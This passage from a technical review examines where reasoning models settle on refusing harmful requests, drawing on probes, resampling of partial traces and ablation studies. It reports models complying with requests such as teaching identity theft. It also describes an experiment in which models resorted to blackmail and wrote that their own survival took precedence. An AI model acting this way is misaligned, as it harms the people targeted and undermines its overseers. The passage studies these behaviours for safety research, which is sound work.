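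They then applied this probe to harmful requests at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace, and called its output the refusal score. In poorly aligned models, the score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the trace and fell abruptly over the last few tokens. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff, and in some cases the score rose at the end.

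The cliff was steeper in the model's deeper layers. The score before the cliff was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family, and well above the average for normal prompts. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention just before the answer. They trace the suppression to a small set of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Silencing some of these heads made the models safer.

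This is the main evidence for the hypothesis that the model reverses its decision at the end. It supports the hypothesis only if a high refusal score in the middle of a trace means that the model is on course to refuse.

### Why the two curves differ

The valley and the cliff seem to contradict each other at the end of the trace, where Ri and colleagues' measure rises and Yin and colleagues' falls. A difference in models can't fully explain this, because the two groups tested some of the same ones. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows the valley in Ri and colleagues' study and is one of the models Yin and colleagues used to measure the cliff.

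| | Ri and colleagues, J(t) | Yin and colleagues, refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones |
| Position | Calculated afresh at each position | Trained at the last token, reused everywhere |
| Meaning of the curve | Distance between the two groups | Average score on harmful requests |
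| End of the trace | Rises | Falls in poorly aligned models |

The two results are compatible at the end of the trace. Suppose a model complies with most harmful requests, and all its traces have a refusal score of about 0.8 in the middle. At the last token, the score rises to 0.9 in traces that end in refusal and falls to 0.1 in the rest. Because most traces end in compliance, the average score drops steeply, producing the cliff. The scores of the two groups also move apart, so J(t) rises.

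The findings are harder to reconcile in the middle of the trace, where the training examples matter. Yin and colleagues' training set contained only harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, so a probe that detected only whether the request was harmful could have scored just as well. Ri and colleagues' labels don't have this problem, because each of their two prompt sets contains both refusals and compliances.

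If Yin and colleagues' probe partly tracks recognised harm, the model could have been on course to comply the whole time, and the cliff may not be a reversal. In the middle of a trace, the model isn't about to start an answer, so recognised harm could dominate the score and keep it high. At the last tokens, the hidden state also has to determine how the answer begins. In a trace heading for compliance, it takes on features that precede a helpful answer, which the probe learned to associate with UltraChat, and the score falls. This explanation would also fit the traces in which models write that a request is a serious crime and then answer it.

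This explanation is an inference from the design, and Yin and colleagues' reading could still be right for some models. Silencing attention heads shows that processing near the end can affect the outcome, but not what the outcome would have been earlier. A training set that also included harmful requests the model answered would allow a direct test. If the score stayed high in the middle of traces that end in compliance, the case for a late reversal would be much stronger.

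### A drop at the first token

Yang and colleagues found a fall at the other end of the trace. They compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to chat models from the same families. They did not train a probe on outcomes. They identified the attention heads that contributed most to refusal in a chat model, silenced them, and measured how the hidden states changed. This gave a refusal vector v for each layer, and they measured how strongly a hidden state h points along these vectors:

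S_t = (1/L) Σ h_{l,t} · v_l

The sum runs over the model's L layers, and t is the token's position. To check that the vectors also worked in the distilled models, the researchers added them to the hidden states while the models responded to harmful requests. In the 8-billion-parameter model, adding them lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%.

While the models processed harmful prompts, S_t in the distilled models partly matched S_t in the chat models. At the first generated token, S_t stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the distilled ones. Yang and colleagues call this drop onset refusal collapse. Over 100 harmful prompts, the gap between each pair of models widened at that token by 189% of the average size of S_t for the 8-billion-parameter model, 100% for the 14-billion one and only 20% for the 7-billion one.

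Part of the drop may reflect how the two kinds of model begin their responses. The chat models often open a refusal with "I'm sorry", while the distilled models seldom do. Yang and colleagues chose the attention heads by their effect on whether the next word was "Sure" or "I", so the refusal vectors may partly represent that the model is about to write "I". If so, a distilled model would score low at its first token even on requests it later refuses.

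Two of Yang and colleagues' own results support this. They divided responses to harmful requests by outcome and found that words such as "Okay" rose to the top of the model's predictions in the deep layers in both groups. They also measured S_t on harmless prompts, where there was no refusal to lose. It still dropped noticeably in the 8-billion-parameter model, though it was fairly stable in the 7-billion-parameter one.

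The drop is also consistent with Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is predictable at the same point, because AUROC depends only on how requests are ranked. If the refusal signal falls from 10 to 5 on requests the model will refuse and from 6 to 1 on requests it will answer, the average drops but the two groups are still as easy to separate.

Yang and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence that the start of the trace matters. They worked in both the 7-billion-parameter and the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion model, the safety prefixes lowered the attack success rate from 37.4% to between 3.5% and 10.5%, and adding the refusal direction lowered it to 7.4%. But a larger drop didn't bring a larger benefit. Adding the direction lowered the rate by 34 percentage points in the 7-billion model and 30 in the 8-billion model, although the gap had widened about nine times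 as much in the 8-billion model. Two models are only weak evidence, but the result suggests that the intervention does something more general than repair the collapse.

They also built SafeToken to test whether position matters. They kept the model frozen, trained a single artificial token on 1,000 safety examples, and inserted it where the trace begins. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell to 2.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter one. A token trained the same way for the start of the prompt gave rates of 41.9% and 64.9%, higher than with no token. A learned token therefore works much better after the request than before it. They did not compare either position with one later in the trace, so the result doesn't show that the first token of the trace is the best place to intervene.

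SafeToken also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that sound unsafe, over-refusal rose from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8-billion one. SafeToken was less effective against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, the 8-billion model still complied 23.2% of the time, down from 50.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks interfere with the model's recognition of harm, which happens before SafeToken acts.

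### Early answers outside safety

Work on ordinary questions helps to show what early predictability means. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when the final answer to a multiple-choice question becomes predictable in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they compared predictions of the final answer from a probe, from the model itself when forced to answer at that point, and from a second language model that read the trace so far.

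On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the second model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues calculated the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the second model's. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the benchmarks. Smaller models settled on an answer later for the same questions. In the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

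*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports a similar pattern in five small chat models that wrote out their reasoning before answering yes-or-no questions. Just before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the answer almost perfectly when the task was to spot anachronisms, with an AUROC of at least 0.988, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning helped most on logical deduction, where one model's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%.

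If safety follows the same pattern, first-token probes should do well on clear-cut requests and worse on borderline ones. Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts and still found a high AUROC. This may be because deciding whether to refuse is more like recall than logical deduction, even when the request is cleverly disguised. Or the clearer cases in their prompt sets may account for most of the score. They could check the second explanation by scoring the probe separately on prompts where repeated runs disagree.

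Boppana and colleagues' results also show why a weak signal in the middle of a trace is hard to interpret. Their linear probes on single tokens scored near chance across positions, but their attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far and combine the hidden states accordingly, succeeded on the same traces. The hidden states therefore contained the information, though no single token carried it reliably. A probe trained for one fixed position can still work well, as Ri and colleagues' first-token probe does. Applying a probe at positions it wasn't trained on, as Yin and colleagues did, is riskier.

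A confident prediction can also change. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. It started from Python 2 syntax, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the difference between the versions came up in the text, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Averaging over many traces hides such jumps, because the average curve looks gradual even if individual traces switch suddenly at different points.

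Sentences that reconsider or backtrack were about twice as common in traces where the probe was less confident (4.5% of steps, compared with 2.0%). This suggests that they usually accompany real uncertainty, and the same may be true of some spontaneous safety cues. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between these sentences and changes in the probe's output. The sentences tended to follow the changes in DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, but seemed to come first in GPT-OSS-120B. The order also varied with the size of the window they used.

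A predictable answer isn't necessarily fixed, and the clearest evidence comes from the anachronism task in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. The researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. Every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis instead, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answer, but they often followed different reasoning when given it.

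The same could be true of refusal. A probe at the first token predicts how a trace will end when the model writes it undisturbed, but it can't predict how the trace would end with a different sentence in it, such as a reminder.

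## Resampling from partial traces to find where the decision forms

Resampling can test a probe's forecast by generating many continuations of a partial trace and checking how they end. If they all end in refusal, the text up to the cut was enough to settle the outcome, but if half end in compliance, the outcome was still open.

Resampling makes it easier to establish cause and effect than probing does. The model continues a partial trace in the same way whether it wrote the text itself or a researcher pasted it in. Two partial traces for the same prompt differ only in their text, so if one leads to refusal far more often than the other, the text caused the difference. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single trace can't show this, because the model could have written many others for the same prompt.

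### Two ways to continue from a cut

After cutting a trace, the researcher can let the model keep thinking or make it answer at once. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used the first approach on maths problems. They cut each trace at every sentence and had a distilled 14-billion-parameter model finish it 100 times from each cut. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the second approach, called forced answer completion. After each step of the trace, the researcher adds the marker that ends thinking and the first words of an answer, then records how the model completes the answer. This gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning.

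The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose a model always starts by sketching a helpful answer, checks its policy in the tenth sentence and then refuses:

| Cut after | Refusals if the model keeps thinking | Refusals if the model must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Sentence 9 | 100% | 0% |
| Sentence 10 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the outcome is certain from the start, but forced answers make the model's decision appear to change at sentence 10.

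Bogdan and colleagues point out that if the model reliably writes a crucial sentence late in the trace, forcing an answer before that sentence can't show which earlier sentences led to it. They used the same 20 traces to compare forcing an answer with letting the model keep thinking. With forced answers, sentences that carried out calculations changed the answer most. When the model could keep thinking, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more, and the calculations mattered less, probably because they followed from the plan.

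### How much the trace matters

Yamaguchi and colleagues first tested whether the trace affects refusal. They used three distilled models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies in its trace. The main dataset had 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this test, they added 500 borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the prompts in the main dataset.

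For each prompt, a model wrote five traces, and for each trace it wrote five answers. A judge model, which didn't see the traces, scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance):

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is scored 0 or 1, and the judge's ratings for specificity and convincingness also run from 0 to 1. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a prompt with the standard deviation of the five scores from a single trace. For example, if one trace always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the prompt and 0 for each trace.

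| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt only | Standard deviation, trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, hardly any remained, so the trace almost entirely determined whether the model refused.

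Some of the reduction would occur even if the trace had no effect, because the standard deviation of five scores tends to be smaller than that of 25. If every answer had a 10% chance of full compliance, whatever the trace, the average standard deviation would be about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.17 for five. That 38% reduction matches Qwen3-8B's, so that model's average is weak evidence by itself that the trace has an effect. With all-or-nothing scores, sample size can account for a reduction of at most about 60%, well below the 93% for GPT-OSS-20B.

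Individual prompts give clearer evidence. When a prompt asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to teach someone identity theft, the ten answers from each of its five traces all got the same score, which was 0 for three traces and 1 for the other two. If each answer had a 40% chance of complying regardless of the trace, ten answers from one trace would all agree less than 1% of the time, yet they agreed for all five traces. So on at least some prompts, the decision forms after the model starts writing.

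### Early commitment and gradual commitment

To find where in the trace the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose outcomes had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 once the trace was fixed. For these prompts, different traces lead to different outcomes, but each complete trace leads to only one. They sampled 32 of these prompts for each model, cut the traces after every sentence, and had the model finish each partial trace ten times. The model could keep thinking after the cut.

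This selection guarantees that the variation starts high and ends near zero, so the finding is where in the trace it falls. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it fell sharply near the start, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually over the whole trace. Averaging alone doesn't explain the gradual decline, because the individual GPT-OSS-20B traces that Yamaguchi and colleagues display also shift gradually.

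They suggest that distillation may explain the contrast, because a model that imitates another model's traces may pick up the form of deliberation without its function. They also note that the two models differ in size as well as training.

The difference may also come from the prompts, which Yamaguchi and colleagues selected separately for each model. The examples for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B are plainly harmful, such as the identity-theft request or one for a fake news story to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, such as a question about which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm, or a request for a social media post opposing surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B refuses most plainly harmful requests every time, so they rarely meet the selection criteria. Any model may take longer to settle on a decision when a request is borderline. To separate this effect from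 that of training, researchers would have to find prompts on which both models give mixed results.

Distilled models don't always commit early on other tasks. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 traces, one per question, in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in longer and longer portions of the trace, and had the model finish the response 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the trace, and no single sentence was responsible. So if distillation contributes to early commitment on harmful requests, it probably does so through what the model learned about refusals in particular.

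### Opening sentences

Since the outcome often settled after one sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested opening sentences directly. They took openings from the model's own traces, forced a new trace to begin with each one and generated 15 responses. They also tried the same openings on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows the average compliance scores for the identity-theft prompt, with the part of each opening that differs most:

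| Part of the opening sentence | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| "this really concerning question where someone is asking" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "trying to figure out how someone could commit identity theft" | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

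With one opening sentence, the 8-billion-parameter model refused every time, and with another it nearly always complied, even though all five sentences restate the same request and their differences seem trivial. The prompt was the same throughout, so the opening sentence caused the difference.

Only one of these openings contains a safety cue, the phrase "really concerning". That opening scored 0.07, no lower than the 0.00 for the plain statement that someone is asking. Refusal on this prompt therefore did not require an explicit cue.

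The openings follow a pattern. Yamaguchi and colleagues list 28 of them for six prompts. In nine, the model writes that someone or "the user" is asking for something, and none of these scored above 0.07 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Another 16 take on the task directly, with scores from 0.18 to 0.99. The remaining three mention a user, a request or a query without saying that anyone is asking, and scored 0.11 or lower. Presenting the request as someone else's may make it easier for the model to decline. An opening such as "I'm trying to figure out how…" resembles the start of a maths solution, and the model may carry on as if solving a problem. This pattern comes from a few selected prompts, so it needs testing on new ones.

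These results place the decision in the restatement of the request, slightly earlier than Zhou and colleagues' key sentence, which follows the restatement. A probe at the first token would miss the decision, since every opening starts with "Okay" or "Alright" and the wording diverges later.

Most openings had similar effects in both models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the models inherited the same associations from their shared teacher, DeepSeek-R1. To support this, they would need to show that the effect is weaker in models with a different teacher, because any model might respond to these openings in the same way.

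The origin of the sentences probably matters too. In scenarios where models blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects than those written by hand or taken from other models or other traces, which had little effect on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues used only openings that the 8-billion-parameter model had written for the same prompts, so openings written by a developer could work less well.

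### Agreement after a fifth of the trace

Ri and colleagues used resampling to measure how often the outcome remains open across all their harmful and benign prompts. For each prompt, they generated eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight answers, the variation at that cut is 4q(1−q), which they average over traces to get the continuation variance. The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1:

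| Refusals among eight answers | q | 4q(1−q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The values then fall symmetrically, reaching 0 again when all eight answers are refusals.

For comparison, Ri and colleagues calculated that the result would be 0.875 if every answer were a fair coin flip. It is below 1 because eight flips often split unevenly, such as five to three. If the true chance of refusal is p, the expected value for n answers is 4p(1−p)(n−1)/n, which gives 7/8 when p = 0.5 and n = 8.

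The measured continuation variance was far lower. It was below 0.2 in all four models at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly follows the course set in the first part of the trace, and that later thinking rarely changes it.

Many cases could still be undecided even with an average below 0.2. Nearly every partial trace could have about a 6% chance of producing the less common outcome, or more than three quarters could be completely settled while up to 23% were as uncertain as a coin flip. A reminder would have very different chances of working in these two situations. The full distribution of q would distinguish them.

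The average also doesn't show that the first fifth of the trace settled the decision. To show that, Ri and colleagues would need the same measure at 0%, from the prompt alone. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that it could already be low in some models. Four times the variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed twice its standard deviation. Based on the average standard deviations for prompts alone, the equivalent of continuation variance would therefore be at most 0.09 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B. The values could be higher for Ri and colleagues' prompts, which are harder. Still, a low result at 20% may mostly reflect prompts that the model treats the same way every time.

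Variance can also be low at successive cuts even when the outcome changes between them. In the earlier example of the policy check at sentence 10, forced answers were unanimous at every cut, so continuation variance would be 0 throughout, even though the answers switched from compliance to refusal. Ri and colleagues' own results show some change in outcomes, since more thinking before a forced answer tended to raise compliance in most models. Comparing q at different cuts of the same trace would be a better way to establish that an outcome rarely changes after 20%.

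*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) offers a correlational check on the same idea by scoring the harmfulness of traces and answers for 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. This fits Ri and colleagues' account, but the harmful trace and the harmful answer could also both follow from a decision the model reached before the trace began.

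### When the text changes its stance

Ri and colleagues compared cuts within the same trace when they studied stance oscillations. They generated four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral, and each sentence received the majority label. In a check on 436 traces, the three models all agreed on 64.4% of the sentences and gave three different labels on only 1.3%.

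A sentence that raises a safety concern counts as leaning towards refusal. A spontaneous cue that follows compliance-leaning text therefore counts as an oscillation, so this analysis tests whether such cues matter.

For each oscillation, Ri and colleagues cut the trace at the last sentence with the old stance and again at the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final answers from each cut and compared the refusal rates. For example, if the rate rises from 20% to 70% after a passage that turns towards refusal, the passage has shifted the outcome by 50 percentage points in the direction of its text. They call oscillations with no statistically significant shift "performative".

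Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one oscillation, depending on the model. Between 71% and 92% of the oscillations had no significant effect. About 74% occurred when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of the answers from the first cut agreed. Of the significant shifts, 87% to 98% went in the direction the text implied.

| Model | Oscillations per trace | Significant oscillations per trace |
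|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Olmo-3-7B-Think changed its stance more than four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, but it made significant changes only about twice as often. So the number of stance changes in a trace is a poor guide to how many of them matter.

The consistent direction of the significant shifts is good evidence that most of them are real. With so many oscillations to test, some shifts would appear significant by chance, but about half of those would go the wrong way.

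The large share of stance changes without an effect is harder to interpret because it includes two cases. In one, the model is on course to comply, raises a concern and complies anyway. In the other, it is already on course to refuse but begins with a sentence that sounds helpful, then writes that the request is disallowed. This also counts as a change of stance, but the refusal rate was already near 100% and could hardly rise. Only the first case suggests that a safety cue failed to have an effect it might have had.

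The test can also miss moderate effects. With 100 answers from each cut, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

More importantly, an oscillation is a change from an earlier stance, so the test never includes the first sentence that takes one. Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues found the largest effects at the opening in a distilled model. A safety cue in the first sentence could therefore decide the outcome without appearing in these figures. Ri and colleagues show only that cues seldom change the model's answer when they arrive after it has taken the opposite stance.

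Sentences that look like reasons can have little effect in other settings too. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which four models resorted to blackmail and sometimes wrote that their own survival took precedence. The researchers resampled the trace from each such sentence until its meaning no longer appeared later in the trace, which took only about one to four attempts. Removing these statements hardly changed whether the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

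Researchers resampled repeatedly because a model often writes a similar sentence soon after the original is removed. Safety cues could also reappear. If a researcher cuts a trace just before "Wait, is this harmful?" and lets it continue, the model may write the same question two sentences later. Removing the cue will then appear to have no effect on the outcome, even if the refusal depends on the concern.

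### Whether the two studies conflict

Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking has little influence on the decision, while Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace causally affects it. They used resampling differently:

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues, by sentence | Ri and colleagues, continuation variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 32 per model, selected because the outcome depends on the trace | All harmful and benign prompts together |
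| After the cut | The model keeps thinking | The model gives its final answer |
| Position of cuts | After every sentence | Every fifth of the trace |
| Responses per cut | 10 | 8 |
| Low variation means | Further thinking seldom leads to a different outcome | Answers given at this point agree |

In describing continuation variance, Ri and colleagues mention only "final responses" from each partial trace and don't specify whether the model could finish thinking first. Their appendices suggest that it had to answer immediately. According to the caption for a related test with the same kind of cuts, the model must produce a final answer once the trace has been truncated. They also added the marker that closes the trace to end the fewer than 1% of ordinary traces that reached the length limit. The oscillation test likewise samples final answers from truncated traces. The model therefore very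 probably could not think any further after the cut in any of these measurements.

The choice of prompts explains much of the apparent conflict. GPT-OSS-20B is the only model whose outcome both studies tracked along the trace. Its variation declined gradually in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test but was already low 20% of the way through in Ri and colleagues'. Both results can be true if GPT-OSS-20B gives the same outcome every time on most prompts and takes much of the trace to settle the rest. The selected prompts show what happens when the outcome is open, and the pooled prompts show that this is uncommon, so neither set gives a good estimate of what the other measures.

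The results do not conflict for distilled models that commit in their first sentence, because Ri and colleagues' 20% cut comes after that sentence in all but very short traces. In a 30-sentence trace, the first fifth covers six sentences, so the cuts are too far apart to show whether the model decided before the trace, in the first sentence or in the sixth.

Researchers still disagree about whether later thinking can redirect the model. Ri and colleagues infer that it rarely does, but their method forces the model to answer early, which cuts off the later thinking. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the thinking continue, and on the prompts they selected, GPT-OSS-20B could still reach either outcome well into the trace. Their design suits this question better, though their results cover only two models and a small, unusual set of prompts.

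Forcing an answer also may not stop the model from reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning on maths problems, found that some models make up for a very early cut by continuing to reason in the answer, though GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer, as instructed. If some models also kept reasoning in their answers to safety prompts, those answers would reflect some thinking done after the cut, and the size of this effect would differ between models.

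Forced answers don't always make decisions look early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used them on a small chat model, Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct, with 200 grade-school maths problems. Of the problems the model eventually got right, fewer than 5% had the correct answer after the first step, and accuracy rose step by step. But a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, while a safety decision has only two outcomes. A model that has barely processed a request may still give the same default response every time, and its forced answers will agree as closely as if the decision had already formed.

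Testing the same safety traces both by forcing an answer at a cut and by letting the model keep thinking would distinguish its default answer from a decision it reaches through further reasoning, much as Bogdan and colleagues did for maths. If the model complies whenever it must answer at the 20% cut but refuses when it can keep thinking, the later part of the trace changes the outcome. If both approaches give the same outcome on prompts with mixed results, Ri and colleagues' conclusion would hold even where the outcome was open at the start.

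## Removing cues, thinking and internal components

Probes predict refusals, while ablation removes a part of the model or its trace to test whether refusals depend on it. If the refusal rate falls, the refusals depended on that part, unless removing it also damaged something else. If the rate stays the same, the refusals may not have depended on the part, or something else may have produced them in its absence.

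### Removing one sentence

The ways of taking a sentence out of a trace differ in what they leave behind:

| Method | What remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence from the finished trace | Everything before and after it | Later sentences may repeat or respond to it |
| Block attention to the sentence | The whole text, but later tokens can't draw on the sentence | Same, and the model runs in an unusual state |
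| Cut before the sentence and resample | Only the text before it | The model may write it again |
| Resample until its meaning stays away | The text before it and a continuation without that meaning | May also remove refusals that didn't depend on it |

Suppose the cue is "Wait, could this help someone break into a building?" and the next sentence is "Burglars do use shims." If a researcher deletes only the cue, the reasoning still mentions burglars, so the refusal rate may hardly change.

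In their maths traces, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention from all later tokens to a chosen sentence and measured how much the probabilities of those tokens changed. This isolates the sentence's direct effect on each later sentence, but it assumes that the model still behaves normally with part of its context hidden. They checked the results against those from resampling, which doesn't need this assumption. The two sets were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the two methods measure partly different things.

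Resampling discards everything that followed from the sentence, but the model may then write something equivalent. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only continuations whose next sentence differed in meaning from the original, according to a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They defined the importance of a sentence S as

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

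D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

This filter checks only the next sentence, so the same idea can return later. Macar and colleagues addressed this problem in the blackmail scenario with a stricter measure, repeated resampling. With the one-sentence filter, all types of sentence looked about equally important, but the stricter measure separated plans from statements about self-preservation, which scored about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes, each starting at 50%, those scores would correspond to a shift of about 2 to 4 percentage points.

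The stricter measure would be harder to interpret for safety cues, because a model that is about to refuse usually gives a reason. Suppose 65% of continuations end in refusal when the cue stays in, and a researcher generates 100 new continuations from just before it:

| New continuations | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern again | 60 | 54 |
| Never raise it | 40 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 58 |

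Across all 100 continuations, refusals fall only from 65% to 58%, which probably understates the effect of the concern, since most continuations raised it again. Refusals fall to 10% among the 40 that never raised it. This probably overstates the effect, because excluding every trace that mentions harm also excludes most of the traces that would have ended in refusal anyway. Macar and colleagues avoid discarding whole traces by resampling each time the idea returns. But each replacement sentence must still omit the concern, so with safety cues this method could also push the trace away from refusal.

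### Replacing a sentence

Researchers can also replace a cue with another sentence. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To make on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. In the resampling experiments, these edits changed the outcome much more than handwritten ones.

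The gap was much smaller in the text right around the edit. In the blackmail scenario, a change of plan followed 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the model's own. Handwritten sentences therefore often changed the next step but had little effect on the final outcome. Macar and colleagues report that the model often ignored or quickly overrode off-policy edits, which tended to seem out of place.

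This matters for removal as well as insertion. If a researcher replaces a safety cue with handwritten filler, the model may soon return to its earlier reasoning, and the cue will seem unimportant even if it isn't.

Handwritten text isn't always weak, however. The safety prefixes that Yang and colleagues tested had a lasting effect, perhaps because they come at the start of a trace, when the model has no earlier reasoning to return to.

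The effect of an edit may also depend on how difficult the case is. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) altered a step in the trace and tracked how closely the hidden states matched a direction associated with safety. The alteration changed this measure for many steps in hard cases, while in easy cases an inserted safety-related sentence raised it only briefly. This is consistent with the trace mattering most when the outcome is still open, but the paper did not measure whether the model refused.

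### The missing test for safety cues

No published study appears to have removed spontaneous safety cues from traces, prevented them from returning, and measured the change in refusals. This is a serious gap, because such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether the cues affect refusals.

The closest substitute is Ri and colleagues' test of stance oscillations. They almost certainly forced the model to answer, which kept it from raising a concern again but also hid any effect that works through later thinking. Yong and Bach's rewriting test is also close, but they rewrote sentences that argued for compliance, and they measured hidden states rather than refusals.

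A better test would start with prompts that the model refuses only some of the time. The researcher would replace each cue with a sentence the model might have written there, and let the model finish thinking. They would then report the refusal rate separately for continuations that raised the concern again and those that didn't, which would give a rough range for the cue's effect, as in the example of 100 continuations.

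### Shortening and lengthening the trace

Removing the whole trace is easier than removing a cue, and researchers have done it since the first open reasoning models appeared. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, compared the normal behaviour of models in the DeepSeek-R1 series with three other settings:

- ZeroThink: the researchers supply an empty trace, so the model answers immediately.
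- LessThink: they supply a very short trace saying that the request doesn't need much thought.
- MoreThink: they stop the model from ending its trace, sometimes by adding "Wait", until they have done so ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

All three settings made responses safer than normal thinking did, and ZeroThink helped most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong safety instinct, and that removing the trace prevents unsafe reasoning from leading to an unsafe answer. They suggest that MoreThink helps by giving the model room to reflect on what it has written. Both shorter and longer traces improved safety, so safety doesn't simply rise or fall with the length of the trace.

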